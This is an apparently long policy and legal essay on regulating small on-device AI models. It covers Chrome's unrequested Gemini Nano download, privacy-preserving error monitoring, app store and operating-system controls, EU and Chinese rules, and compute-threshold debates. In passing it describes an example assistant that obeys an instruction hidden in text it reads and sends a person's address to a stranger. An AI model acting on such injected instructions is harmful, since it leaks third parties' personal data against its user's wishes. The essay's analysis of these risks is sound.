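In May 2026 Alexander Hanff, whom Quartz describes as a Swedish computer scientist and lawyer, reported that Chrome was installing a file of about 4 GB, containing Gemini Nano, on people's computers without asking them. That Privacy Guy's *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device* describes how he found it on a Mac. On 23 April he had created a new Chrome profile for an automated audit, in which software opened websites and left each one on screen for five minutes, with nobody touching the keyboard or mouse. The next day, according to the operating system's file log, Chrome created a folder for the model at 16:38 and moved the finished file into place about 14 minutes later. Chrome's own records showed that it had checked whether the computer's hardware qualified for the model.

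Hanff also reported, based on accounts from Windows users, that Chrome restored the file if the user deleted it. Google's help page later supported these accounts with a warning that deleting the files by hand does not prevent future downloads, as Kerns (2026) noted in *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants to install local AI*.

Google and Hanff disagree about what triggers the download, but on either account Chrome did not ask the user. Google's developer documentation says that Chrome downloads the model when a website first tries to use it. On a new profile with scam detection active, a website can sometimes trigger the download just by checking whether the model is available. Hanff's software was visiting websites with a new profile, so one of them may have triggered the download this way. But he also found a setting for background downloads switched on. In June, Windows Report's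 *Google Is Testing a 'High-Engagement Signal' Trigger for Chrome's 4GB AI Model* described a proposed code change that would make Chrome wait for signs that someone uses its AI features. That change, which left the old trigger in the code, would have had little point if every download already waited for a request.

Google replied that it had offered the model in Chrome since 2024, according to Thurrott's *Google Clarifies How Chrome’s Built-In AI Features Use Local Storage*. It said the model detected scams without sending data to the cloud, and that Chrome would remove it if the computer ran low on resources. Google also said it had begun introducing a switch in February that removes the model and stops further downloads. *Commotion about unsolicited AI file downloads in Chrome* reports that the switch was still missing when the German technology site heise online looked for it. By August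 the switch was in Chrome's system settings.

### Consent to a model, and to its repair

Hanff's main legal argument rests on Article 5(3) of the EU's ePrivacy Directive, the rule behind cookie banners. It requires a user's consent before anyone stores information on their device or reads information already there. One exception covers storage that is strictly necessary for a service the user has explicitly requested. Hanff argues that a model file is stored information, that Chrome works without it, and that most users never requested the features it powers. An off switch does not meet the consent requirement, because consent must come before the file is stored. He also alleges breaches of the GDPR's rules on transparency and data protection by design.

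The wording of the rule strongly supports the argument, because it covers any information, personal or not. Google could reply that people who choose a browser expect it to protect them from scams, and that the model is part of that protection. That reply might justify a small security component, but it is less convincing for a 4 GB file that also helps with writing and organising tabs. It is also hard to square with the switch Google provides, which lets people use Chrome without the model.

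If Hanff is right, his argument could also apply to repairs, because a new model file is stored information whether it adds a feature or fixes a fault. But the Cyber Resilience Act will require automatic security updates to be on by default where appropriate, with a way for the user to refuse them. The two laws are compatible if a company asks before it first installs a model and explains then that fixes will follow automatically, but less so if it uses the same permission to deliver a model with new abilities.

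The website ConductAtlas found that no regulator had taken enforcement action over the download by mid-May, and none appears to have announced any since. National regulators enforce the ePrivacy Directive, and they do so unevenly. According to a summary printed with That Privacy Guy's *GTA 6, player profiling and the law*, Malta's regulator told Hanff that these rules did not protect people in Malta against companies established elsewhere. Hanff's complaint concerned Anthropic's desktop app, not Chrome. France's regulator has taken a broader view of its powers, and in 2020 it fined Google €100 million over advertising cookies.

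The dispute also continues over how Chrome describes its local models. Chrome 147 described them as working "without sending your data to Google servers", but Chrome 148 dropped those words, as heise online's *Chrome* confirmed on one of its own computers. That Privacy Guy argues that the old promise was false, that it was about to become false, or that Google's lawyers no longer wanted to defend it. Heise suggests a less sinister explanation, that Google may have been preparing to let websites use the model. A website can send the model's output to its own server even if Google receives nothing. The deletion is not evidence that Chrome sends private data to Google.

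In October, Hanff (2026) reported that around 30 of 100 leading English-language websites were using Chrome's AI interface for Google advertising, fingerprinting, or both. Fingerprinting means recognising a device by its technical characteristics, such as whether it can run the model. Hanff does not explain in his short post how he identified each site's purpose, so the figure needs confirmation.

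The Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE) has raised a similar complaint about phones. In *DMA* (2026), it asked the European Commission to stop companies from silently reinstalling AI components that Android users had removed. It made the request in a consultation under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms. The Commission adopted its decision in July and describes it as giving competing AI services access to 11 Android features.

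The Chrome case is about who controls delivery. The model involved probably has well over a billion parameters, and people noticed it partly because it took up so much disk space. The compressed version of FunctionGemma that researchers put on a phone was about a fourteenth of the size, small enough to arrive unnoticed in an ordinary app update. Storage would be a much weaker complaint against such a model, but consent would matter more because the model could act on the owner's email and contacts.

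### Monitoring a model without watching its user

People who object to Chrome's download would probably also object to an assistant sending their commands to its maker. But even careful testing misses some errors that appear only in real use.

A local log is the least intrusive way to keep a record. For each action, the app could store the time, the transcribed request, the function call, the versions of the app and model, and whether the user confirmed. At about a kilobyte per entry, the log would grow by less than 4 MB a year for someone who gave ten commands a day.

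Such a log would explain all three of the assistant's failures. It would show that the user asked for Saturday's screenshots and the model selected the whole week. It would also show whether "fifteen" became "fifty" in transcription or in the model. If it kept the text the model processed, it would contain the instruction that led to Anna's address. A user could export the relevant entries and use them in a liability claim, since the original request is otherwise hard to prove. From December 2027 the Cyber Resilience Act will require products to record security-related activity, such as access to data, and to let users opt out.

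Even a log that never leaves the phone creates a privacy risk. A controlling partner who can unlock the phone could read months of requests, including words that other people wrote. Encryption and automatic deletion after a month or so would reduce the risk. The company also learns nothing from the log unless the user chooses to send it.

The company can collect aggregate counts across all its users of unreadable calls, payments cancelled at the confirmation screen and deletions that the user reversed. The app cannot count wrong actions directly, because software that could recognise them could also have prevented them. A cancelled payment may mean that the model chose the wrong recipient, or that the user changed their mind.

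The company can add noise so that no single answer reveals much. Suppose each phone reports whether its owner cancelled a payment that week. The app first tosses a virtual coin. On heads it answers truthfully, and on tails it answers yes or no at random. If p is the true share of owners who cancelled and q is the share of phones that answer yes, then:

q = p/2 + 1/4, so p = 2q − 1/2

If 4 percent of owners cancelled a payment, about 27 percent of phones will report "yes". With 10,000 phones, the company can estimate the true share to within about 1.7 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence. With 500 phones, the margin is nearly 8 points, too wide to reveal most problems. The method therefore suits Google much better than a small app company. It would almost certainly miss an error that affected one owner in a thousand. It also protects privacy less if the same phone reports every week,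 because the noise gradually averages out.

Opt-in reports are better for rare errors. After a mistake, the user presses a button, sees exactly what the app would send, removes anything private and agrees to send the rest. The company gets the request and the wrong call together, which it needs to reproduce the fault. But most people will not bother, and nobody can report an error they have not noticed. The report may also contain information about other people who have not agreed to share it.

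| Method | What the company learns | Who might see private information | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local log | Nothing, until the user exports it | Anyone with access to the phone | Users must know that it exists |
| Aggregate counts | How often certain signs of trouble occur | Few people, if the company adds noise | Needs many users and misses rare errors |
| Opt-in reports | The details of individual failures | The company's staff | Few and unrepresentative reports |

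Some companies collect much more. According to the support page for *Help me write*, a writing feature in Chrome, Google can by default use consumers' data from the feature to improve its models. The data may include prompts and outputs, and human reviewers may read it. Hanff lists *Help me write* among the features that use the local model, so having a local model does not guarantee that what people type stays on the device.

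The ePrivacy rule that Hanff applies to Chrome's download also covers reading information from a device. A company would therefore usually need consent even to collect anonymous error counts, unless they were strictly necessary for something the user had requested. Asking for consent reduces the number of phones that send these counts, which hurts small companies most because they have few phones to begin with.

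A local log of deletions, payments and shared contacts, with a button for reporting mistakes, would be the most useful combination for the example assistant. The software company could build both cheaply and put off collecting counts until it had tens of thousands of users. The button has one legal disadvantage for the company, because a report that reveals an attack may start the 24-hour deadline under the Cyber Resilience Act, while a company without a button might never learn of the attack.

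## What app stores and operating systems control

No law described so far requires the software company to add that button or a confirmation screen before a payment. Apple and Google could require both in every app in their stores without waiting for legislation. They can control an app when they review it for listing, while it runs on their operating systems, and when they decide whether to remove it.

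| Control | What it can reveal about the model | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Review before listing | What the developer says the model does, and how it handles a few test commands | Rare errors, and models the app loads later |
| Permissions while the app runs | Which data and phone functions the app uses | Whether a permitted action is the one the user wanted |
| Removal | Faults that users, journalists or researchers report | Faults nobody reports, and copies already on phones |

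### What a reviewer can see

According to Apple's *App Review Guidelines*, experts review every app in the store and software scans each one for malware. Developers must describe new features specifically and may not hide any, so the software company would have to tell Apple that its January update could send payments. Apple rejects health apps whose accuracy claims it cannot validate, but it sets no minimum accuracy for an assistant.

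A reviewer who tries the app may notice a very unreliable model but will probably miss an occasional serious error. A reviewer who gives ten commands to an assistant that is right 90.3 percent of the time has a 64 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. If the assistant pays the wrong person once in a thousand payments, a reviewer who makes ten test payments has a 1 percent chance of seeing the error. Apple received about 7.8 million submissions in 2024, or 150,000 a week, according to its transparency report, so reviewers could not run thousands of tests on each assistant. They could ask the developer for its own test results.

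The company might also replace the model after the review. Apple does not let iPhone apps download or run code that adds or changes features. A model file is mostly numbers used by code already in the app, so a developer could argue that a new model is not code. For apps in the Mac store, Apple also bars downloaded "resources" that would significantly change what reviewers saw, and a model file is clearly a resource. This difference suggests the iPhone rule is narrower. Google's *Device and Network Abuse* policy bars apps from updating themselves outside the Play Store, but it is similarly unclear whether replacing only the model counts as an update.

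Apple may interpret "code" broadly, though. In *Rejected for Guideline 2.5.2*, a developer describes an app whose users shared form templates. The app inserted the user's answers into a prompt and sent it to a server. Apple rejected the app for letting people install apps made by other users. Since Apple treated these templates as apps, it can probably treat a model as code.

A separate Apple guideline makes developers responsible for chatbots and plug-ins that their apps offer but that are not built into the apps. Such software may not use the phone's native functions without Apple's permission. Open Terms Archive's *Apple updates App Store rules on data use, age-gating, external software* also records this restriction. The guideline might cover a model that the assistant downloads after installation, but not the same model inside the original app. Apple could settle this by naming model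 files in its rules and requiring developers to submit any new model file for review when the app can take consequential actions.

### Does a local model share data?

Since November 2025, Apple has required apps to disclose when they share personal data with "third-party AI" and to get explicit permission first. According to iGeeksBlog's *Apple’s New App Review Guidelines Tighten Rules on Apps Sharing Personal Data*, it is unclear whether the rule covers small on-device models.

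The rule is better read as not covering a model that sends no data. Google, a third party, makes FunctionGemma but receives no data when the model runs on someone's phone. *My App Review Rejection* reproduces Apple's explanation to a developer, which supports this reading. Apple told the developer to disclose what data the app would send and who would receive it, and a purely local model has no recipient. If the assistant passes difficult requests to a larger model on another company's server, the rule clearly applies to those requests.

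Developers whose apps work both on the device and in the cloud may find it hard to satisfy Apple. In *iOS App Review*, a developer reports that Apple repeatedly rejected an app module under this rule, despite several changes. The module does most of its work on the device but also has a paid AI feature and cloud storage. The complaint gives only the developer's side, but the repeated message it quotes does not explain what was still wrong.

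The same guideline forbids apps to transmit "someone's personal data" without permission, whether or not they use AI. The assistant that sent Anna's address to a stranger would break this rule, wherever the model ran. Taken literally, the rule would also require Anna's permission before the phone's owner shared her number with a mutual friend, which Apple surely does not intend.

Apple also has a rule that comes close to requiring a confirmation screen. An app may use someone's address book to contact people only when the user asks, one person at a time, and it must first show the user clearly how the message will appear to the recipient. If the example assistant looks up Sam's address and sends an email without first showing it to the user, the software company is probably breaking Apple's rules, although it is not breaking the AI Act. Apple's rule does not cover payments.

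### Conditions on built-in models

Developers who use the phone's own model instead of supplying one must accept further conditions. Law Insider's *Foundation Models Framework Clause Samples* reprints a clause from Apple's licence that requires developers to follow a list of acceptable uses and "maintain reasonable guardrails". They must also keep any adapters, small files that specialise Apple's model, compatible with its current version. Apple can therefore make developers keep up with its changes to the model, but even with a compatible adapter, an app may make different choices than before.

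Google's conditions for Gemini Nano in Chrome include its general list of prohibited uses for generative AI. The list prohibits automated decisions that seriously harm people's rights in areas such as employment if they are made without human supervision. A company that let the browser's model reject job applicants by itself could break Google's terms now, about a year before the AI Act's high-risk rules apply. The licence for Gemma 3, the family that includes FunctionGemma's parent model, has a similar list. Both lists would be hard to enforce, because Google would not normally see what a local model does on a recruiter's laptop.

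Developers who want to follow the terms cannot always tell what they allow. In *Is programmatic use of fm serve from a distributed macOS app permitted?*, one developer asks whether a Mac app may call Apple's local model through a tool that Apple provides. Apple's notice for the tool forbids programmatic use "except as expressly permitted", and the developer cannot tell whether Apple gave that permission by providing the tool.

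Since 2024, Google Play's policy on AI-generated content has required apps such as chatbots and image generators to let users report offensive output from inside the app. The policy was not written for function calls and does not cover errors such as a payment to the wrong person. But Google already expects many developers to build a reporting button, so it could extend the requirement to wrong actions with little extra work for them.

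### Permissions while the app runs

Operating systems already require confirmation for some risky actions. On an iPhone, an app can delete photos from the user's library only after the system shows how many photos will be deleted and the user agrees. The first of the example assistant's accidents could therefore not happen on an iPhone quite as described, because the user would have to approve the deletion of 200 photos after asking to delete a few screenshots. Android shows a similar message before an app deletes photos it did not create, although users can give an app permission to manage their media without asking each time.

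This protection works equally well for a 270-million-parameter model, a much larger one, or a badly written program with no AI. The app's maker also can't easily leave it out, because the operating system draws the screen.

Both companies also limit how much an app can see. Apple tells developers that, where possible, they should use a picker, a system screen where the user selects particular photos or contacts. Google allows broad access to photos only if a picker would not be enough for the app's main purpose. An assistant that must find last Saturday's screenshots by itself needs more than a picker, so this rule would either prevent the feature or require an exception. Google lets an app access text messages and call records only if the user has chosen it as the default for messages, calls or assistance. The software company would have to persuade people to make its product their default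 assistant before the product could read their texts aloud.

The other two accidents show the limits of permissions. If the assistant sends payments through the software company's own connection to a payment service, the phone carries encrypted data that it cannot identify as a payment. Anna's address leaves the phone in a similar way. The user has allowed the app to read contacts and use the internet, and the operating system has no general way to distinguish an unwanted disclosure from a requested one.

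### How apps offer their actions to assistants

Phone makers are building a more orderly way for assistants to use other apps, which also lets the operating system see each action more clearly. Apple calls its system App Intents, and Google calls its AppFunctions. For example, if a bank wants assistants to make payments through its app, its developers describe a "send money" action with a recipient and an amount as its arguments, and the phone adds it to a list of available actions. When the user says "Send Sam fifteen pounds", the assistant's model produces a function call, and the operating system passes it to the bank's app, which carries it out.

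The operating system therefore handles the call after the model has chosen an action and before anyone has lost money. At that point it has the assistant's identity, the requested action and the arguments. It could show the recipient's full name and the amount on a screen that looks the same for every assistant. The operating system would have no record that the user had said fifteen, but the user could notice a different amount on the screen.

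Apple already lets developers request confirmation or require an unlocked phone, and mostly leaves them to decide when to do so. Its guidelines require apps that work with Siri or Shortcuts, Apple's automation tool, to complete a request as directly as possible and ask the user to choose between alternatives only when the task requires it. If the address book contains two Sams, an assistant needs to ask which one the user means, but it may not ask if it is confident about the wrong one.

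A company looking for Apple's rules on actions that apps offer through Siri may find few. In *Are there specific developer integration terms or agreements for Siri*, a developer whose app lets people request time off work by voice reports finding only one section of Apple's developer agreement that mentions App Intents or Siri. The shortage of rules matters little for a time-off request, but App Intents can also support more serious actions.

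A system-wide rule that makes AI models ask the user before risky actions would need a list of those actions. If app makers label their own, a shop that profits from quick purchases may label too few. If the phone maker decides, it has to understand what thousands of apps do. A short list covering payments, permanent deletions, and messages containing someone else's personal details would be a sensible start. Asking before every action would be a mistake, because people soon learn to press "yes" without reading.

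### Google's ban on autonomous control

Assistants can also operate apps by reading the screen and pressing buttons, which requires no cooperation from the app's maker. On Android, the usual tool for this was the accessibility interface, which Google created to help disabled people, for example by reading the screen aloud to blind users. Google's *Use of the AccessibilityService API* now forbids apps from using it to "autonomously initiate, plan, and execute actions or decisions". Apps may still use it to run fixed "if this happens, do that" scripts. Tools made mainly for disabled people are exempt, but general voice assistants are not, even if they help some disabled people.

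Google's *Permissions and APIs that Access Sensitive Information* (2025) justifies the ban on the grounds that such apps can change settings without permission, get around Android's privacy controls, and act without the user's knowledge. These are real dangers, and the ban has no size threshold. It took effect on 28 January 2026, about three months after Google announced it, whereas the Cyber Resilience Act allowed three years between its adoption and its main requirements.

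It is unclear whether the ban covers the example assistant. The user initiates each command, and FunctionGemma may choose only one function, which barely counts as planning, but the model's choice does not follow a fixed script either. The ban would cover an assistant that works out several steps by itself. It applies only to this interface, so the software company could avoid it by using AppFunctions where it has access, or functions built into its own app.

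According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, Google's assistant, Gemini, can operate apps through Computer Control, a part of Android that Google reserves for its own services. Gemini therefore does not depend on the accessibility interface. Google can have good reasons to ban competitors from operating apps through that interface and still gain commercially from the ban.

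### Access for rival assistants in the EU

The Commission's decision of 16 July 2026 under the Digital Markets Act addresses that conflict. It requires Google to give rival assistants free access to features including AppFunctions, Computer Control and phone settings. Rivals can use an action only if app makers and users have agreed to make it available. Rivals will also be able to use the phone's Gemini Nano models, or install their own under the same conditions as Google's and share them with other apps. Google must provide nearly all of this by 1 August 2027.

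The measures are binding. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) explains that the procedure cannot lead to fines, because it specifies what Google must do and does not examine whether Google has broken the law. The Bruegel think tank's working paper *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026) called the draft measures substantive and well targeted, because they cover the access points an assistant needs to work properly on Android.

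Five of the features are sensitive enough that Google may require assistants to be certified before using them. They include the three ways of taking actions: through AppFunctions, by operating the screen, and in the phone's settings. Google must publish the final conditions and begin accepting applications by 1 May 2027, and each assessment must take no more than four weeks.

Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) criticises this arrangement for giving Google too much control over its competitors. Google, or a body it approves, will judge whether an assistant is "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", a condition with no clear measure. A certified assistant may also be suspended if Google has consistent evidence of practices that can seriously harm users, but the decision does not specify how strong that evidence must be. The Commission had said in its earlier decision on Apple's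 devices that a gatekeeper could not choose which companies benefited from access.

The criticism of the vague conditions is persuasive, but some check is justified, because an assistant that obeys instructions hidden in messages becomes more dangerous when it can operate every app on the phone. A published set of tests, run by laboratories that Google does not choose, would address both concerns better than relying on Google's judgement.

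Small models may also be too simple to meet one condition that Wolters Kluwer quotes, "advanced reasoning capabilities" that let an assistant act autonomously on the user's intentions. An assistant built on FunctionGemma might fail for this reason, even if its maker had limited it to a few safe actions. The Commission mentions a separate process, but only for services that are not AI services, so the software company would be left with the ordinary functions Android offers to all apps. Google Play also forbids autonomous control through the accessibility interface, so the company may have to disclaim the same autonomy it must prove to meet the condition Wolters Kluwer quotes.

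The decision leaves room for compulsory confirmation screens. Google may not put rivals through unnecessary extra steps, but the standard is access as effective as Google's own. A payment confirmation screen would be hard to defend if it appeared only for rival assistants, but showing it for Gemini too would treat all assistants alike and protect more people.

Apple is in a similar dispute. In June 2026 it announced that its new assistant, Siri AI, would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU with that year's software. According to Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026), regulators wanted any assistant to have almost unlimited power to read messages, buy things and act in other apps. Apple had proposed giving rival assistants access to the same features through an intermediary called the "Trusted System Agent". It wanted 18 months to introduce this intermediary while Siri AI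 was already available, but the Commission refused.

*Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* quotes the reply of a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, that Apple had been "simply unable" to develop solutions that met EU privacy and security standards. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks* that Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, discussed the matter with Henna Virkkunen on 30 June, but the assistant stayed blocked. In August, Lefebvre (2026) noted in *Siri AI en Europe* that the Commission had published its own account, which differed considerably from Apple's.

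Apple is right that outsiders can hijack assistants, and an intermediary would be a natural place for confirmation screens. But hidden instructions also endanger Siri, and Apple's plan would have given it a long head start and let it run the intermediary its competitors depended on. Too little of the proposal is public to judge whether a shorter delay or outside supervision would have solved the problem.

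### Removal, and whether enforcement works

Removing an app from a store stops new downloads within hours, but usually leaves the copies on people's phones. Removal can also delay repairs, because people with the faulty version cannot get an update through the store until the app returns. Google can also disable harmful apps remotely, but Wolters Kluwer points out that Google's automatic detection has a documented history of false alarms.

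Apple reports that it rejected about 1.9 million app submissions in 2024, roughly a quarter of the total, and removed more than 82,000 apps. These figures do not show how many harmful apps got through, or how many rejections were for safety reasons rather than for problems such as a missing link or a crash.

Prohibited apps can pass app store review. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, reported finding 47 nudification apps in Apple's store and 55 in Google's, although both companies prohibit sexual content of this kind. Apple then removed 28 of them. Reviewers could easily have discovered what these apps did by using them, but they would find it much harder to detect a model that occasionally picks the wrong contact.

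Stores also depend heavily on what developers tell them. In 2023, Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, compared the privacy labels of 40 popular Android apps with the apps' privacy policies and found discrepancies in nearly 80 percent. Google asks developers who use the accessibility interface to fill in a declaration and supply a video. These give reviewers more information than a label, but they would not show what the app does after an update or when the reviewer is not watching.

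The evidence supports using app stores to enforce simple, visible requirements. A reviewer can check in a minute whether an assistant asks before sending money, but the developer's own tests need to cover whether the model understands requests in Hungarian.

### What EU law requires of a store

Apple's and Google's app stores are very large platforms under the Digital Services Act. They must assess every year how they contribute to systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children and fundamental rights, and take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. The maximum fine is 6 percent of worldwide turnover. In October 2025 the European Commission asked both companies how they dealt with nudification and gambling apps.

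Unreliable assistants may not count as a systemic risk. A few misdirected payments do not, but thousands of leaked addresses might, because the Act lists effects on privacy among the risks. The Act does not require stores to check every app in advance, and it forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor. But a store that learns of an illegal app must act quickly or risk losing its protection from liability.

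Developers also get some protection. A platform that removes content must give specific reasons, and the developer can complain for free and then go to an independent dispute body. This would help a developer whose app was removed from the store, but it is less clear that it helps one whose app never passed review, since there was no listing to remove.

Whether an app store is also a "distributor" under the AI Act is unsettled. A store reviews the app, delivers the copy and often takes the payment, which fits the Act's definition well. But the Act preserves the Digital Services Act's rules for intermediaries, and a store can argue that it only hosts what the developer offers. EU product safety law avoids this problem by giving online marketplaces their own category. The AI Act has no such category, so a store is either a distributor or has no role under the Act.

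Whether an app store counts as a distributor would not matter for the example assistant, because distributors have duties only for high-risk systems. From December 2027, a store that was a distributor of the software that ranks job applicants would have to check for the CE mark, the provider's declaration of conformity and the instructions. It would also have to stop supplying the software if it had reason to believe the software broke the rules. These duties mainly involve checking documents, so they could keep out a company that had ignored the Act altogether but would not reveal that the model scored women lower.

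### China's registration rules and the Doubao phone

China relies more on public registration. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services that offer generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. The measures have no compute threshold and no exemption for models that run on a device, so a chatbot on a phone can need registration even if it never connects to a server.

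An assistant that only produces function calls is harder to classify, for the same reason as under the EU's marking duty. Turning on a flashlight, for example, does not influence public opinion. The case for registration would be much stronger if the same assistant also answered questions about the news.

Since September 2025, Chinese law has also required app stores to ask developers whether an app generates content with AI and, if it does, to check the documents on how the app labels that content. This check concerns labels, so it would not prevent a mistaken payment either. The EU has no equivalent for ordinary apps.

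The strongest resistance to phone agents in China came from other apps. In December 2025, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and the manufacturer ZTE released a phone with ByteDance's Doubao assistant, which could operate apps by reading the screen and tapping. Within days, users reported that WeChat, the country's main messaging app, was logging them out. ByteDance switched off the assistant's control of WeChat and then restricted its use in financial apps and some games. Doubao relies on models far larger than those discussed here, but the logouts were a response to automated control, which a small model could also attempt.

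An app can refuse requests from an assistant that the store, the phone maker and the user have all accepted. A bank may do so to prevent fraud, and a shopping app may do so because an assistant does not look at advertisements. Outsiders can find it difficult to tell these motives apart. In the EU, the Commission's measures on AppFunctions leave the choice to app makers, since an assistant can use only the actions they offer.

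### Software from outside the stores

Apple and Google can set rules for apps quickly and with wide effect, but they do so as private companies. Apple calls its guidelines "a living document" and warns that new apps may lead to new rules at any time. No legislature votes on these rules, and the company that writes them also sells competing products. As people become more able to install software from elsewhere, this power matters less for competition, but a store's safety rules also protect them less.

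On iPhones, Apple keeps some control even outside its store. In the EU and Japan, apps from other marketplaces must still pass a shorter review called notarisation. The rules that still apply include those on downloaded code, hidden features and personal data, and the requirement to show how a message will appear before sending it. Apple's ban on pornographic apps does not apply. ConductAtlas (2026) found that in June Apple replaced its mention of the EU and Japan with "some markets and certain platforms". Wolters Kluwer notes that the Commission is examining notarisation in a separate case, so the process may change.

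Android has long let people install apps from websites, and Google Play's policies do not apply to those apps. In 2025 Google said it would require their developers to verify their identity, beginning with four countries in September 2026. Verification should make it easier to find someone to sue, but it does not involve testing the app.

A website that uses the model inside Chrome does not go through an app store. The browser still requires the user's permission for access to the camera and location, and a website normally cannot delete photos or read the address book. But it can act on any account the user has logged in to on that site, including a bank account, where only the bank or the website's developer can ask for confirmation.

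## The case for and against regulating the deployment

The simplest argument for regulating the deployed product is that if only the bank or the website's developer can ask for confirmation, a law requiring it must bind one of them. However, most of the published debate about where to place legal duties concerns much larger models, and each proposal seems strongest against the risk its supporters had in mind.

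### Context, compute, company or store

Frazier and Reddie argue in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance* (2025) that regulators should look first at how people use an AI system. They compare powerful Ford F-150 trucks with small Fiats. If careful drivers take the trucks down a narrow street at 10 miles an hour while inexperienced teenagers drive the Fiats at 90, the Fiats are more dangerous. The same speed limits apply to both vehicles. Similarly, a low-compute system used in a sensitive field may do more harm than a high-compute model that stays in a research laboratory.

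The analogy suits a phone assistant, but road law also regulates vehicles. Manufacturers must meet safety standards before they sell a car, and drivers of heavy lorries need a special licence. The AI Act already contains a good deal of what Frazier and Reddie ask for, because it labels a system "high-risk" based on its use or its role in a regulated product. They mistakenly write that the Act uses measures such as compute to give general-purpose systems that label.

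Their remedy gives much of the work back to model developers, who would disclose their training data. An industry body or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation would then rate models for particular uses, much as video games are rated by age. This could help a rural clinic avoid a model trained mainly on records from North American hospitals. It would help the maker of the example assistant less, because fine-tuning can change a small model's accuracy in ways that are hard to predict from a description of the original training data.

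Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank, prefer compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer. In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, they argue that compute tracks advanced capabilities and is hard to disguise, and that most developers can easily tell whether they are above the threshold. They would add capability tests as a second filter and have a competent body update the threshold regularly.

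Compute thresholds need updating because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, cites research that algorithmic improvements have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, a developer could match today's 10^26 FLOP model in three years with about 6 × 10^24. The article treats a threshold as a filter for deciding which models get closer scrutiny, and acknowledges that small specialised models can be dangerous. When researchers set MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to find toxic molecules, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. Thresholds can take some account of context by varying with the subject. A US executive order, since revoked, set a threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth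 of its general threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies rather than individual models. Their sample text covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. They point to OpenAI's o1-mini, a 2024 model that beat many frontier models at coding but almost certainly fell below the threshold in California's vetoed bill. A company-level rule would also cover failures that don't stem from any model's properties, such as letting a foreign government steal an important algorithm, and would avoid the need to decide when a modified model becomes a new one.

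LawAI replies that the special problems of foundation models come from the models, whose creators vary considerably. Gardhouse and colleagues add that rules limited to large developers may miss capable agents from small companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan largely concede this, saying they have no "very good answer" for serious risks from systems behind the frontier.

Fewer people argue for making the distributor responsible, but the Chinese government comes close. In May 2026, three Chinese agencies issued opinions on AI agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates them. For lower-risk fields such as entertainment and office work, the opinions rely on self-assessment, reporting, industry self-regulation and governance by platforms. The best argument for relying on distributors is that large stores already have wide reach.

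### The same questions for each

LawAI suggests judging a threshold by how well it tracks risk, how hard it is to evade, how clear it is and how easily it adapts. The questions in the table are more practical and concern a small assistant. The answers in the product column apply to a rule based on what the product can do.

| | Model, by compute | Product, by its actions | Company, by spending | App store or operating system |
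|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the party know its duty before release? | Yes, even before training | Yes, once it has chosen the functions | Yes, from its budget | Yes, but a private company may write the rule |
| Can it fix the fault? | Only faults in the parameters | Most faults | Only in its own models and products | It can block an action or add a screen |
| Can an authority check? | Mainly from the developer's records | Yes, by testing the product | Yes, from accounts | Yes, for visible features |
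| Cost to a small developer | Usually none | Direct, but adjustable | None | Low for each rule |
| Main way to avoid it | Distil a larger model | Disguise or divide the functions | Divide spending among subsidiaries | Distribute the app elsewhere |

Rules based on compute or spending do well on clarity and cost to small developers. They cost the maker of the example assistant little because they do not apply to it, so they do nothing about the three accidents. Rules based on the product do best on repair and inspection, which matter most when a known fault is already harming people.

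Rules that apply to companies are harder to evade than they look. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that there are so few frontier developers that an attempt to split one up would be obvious. Distillation is a harder problem for compute thresholds. LawAI suggests that rules on particular uses or risks may need to cover distilled models, but that duties that would only duplicate paperwork need not.

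Developers can plan more easily around an imperfect threshold than an unknown one, and they cannot assume they will know their duties in advance. The American advocacy group ARI (2026) reports that the Trump administration regularly blocks frontier model releases using criteria it has not specified.

### Rules that start from the action

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that an agent's risks depend on its tools, its permissions and the environment it works in. A company can add tools after release, which raises the risk without a matching increase in duties. The example assistant's January update added payments, deletion and contact sharing, but the product remained outside the AI Act's high-risk category.

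In *How are AI agents used?* (2026), Stein of the UK AI Security Institute measures the change by sorting 177,436 publicly available tools for AI agents according to whether they read data, analyse it or act on something outside the agent. Action tools' share of use rose from 27 percent in November 2024 to 65 percent in February 2026. This matters, according to the study, because while an agent's tendency to go wrong depends on the model, the available tools determine whether an error becomes a harmful action. UK financial authorities took part in a trial that used the method to monitor tools for financial transactions.

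The figures provide little information about phones. Software development accounts for 90 percent of the downloads, nobody observed whether the tools were used, and a function inside a phone app would not appear in the data. An authority would have to examine phone apps directly. But the same classification would be easy to apply to them, because the developer has already written down the assistant's functions for the model to read.

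Several governments have begun to classify agents in a similar way. IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, lists an agent's autonomy and the scope and reversibility of its actions as factors in its risk. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes the framework as guidance for organisations. The Chinese opinions call for clear boundaries between decisions reserved for the user, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions an agent may take alone. They also apply to small assistants. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) lists phone assistants among the products that prompted the opinions, and high-level permissions among the sources of risk.

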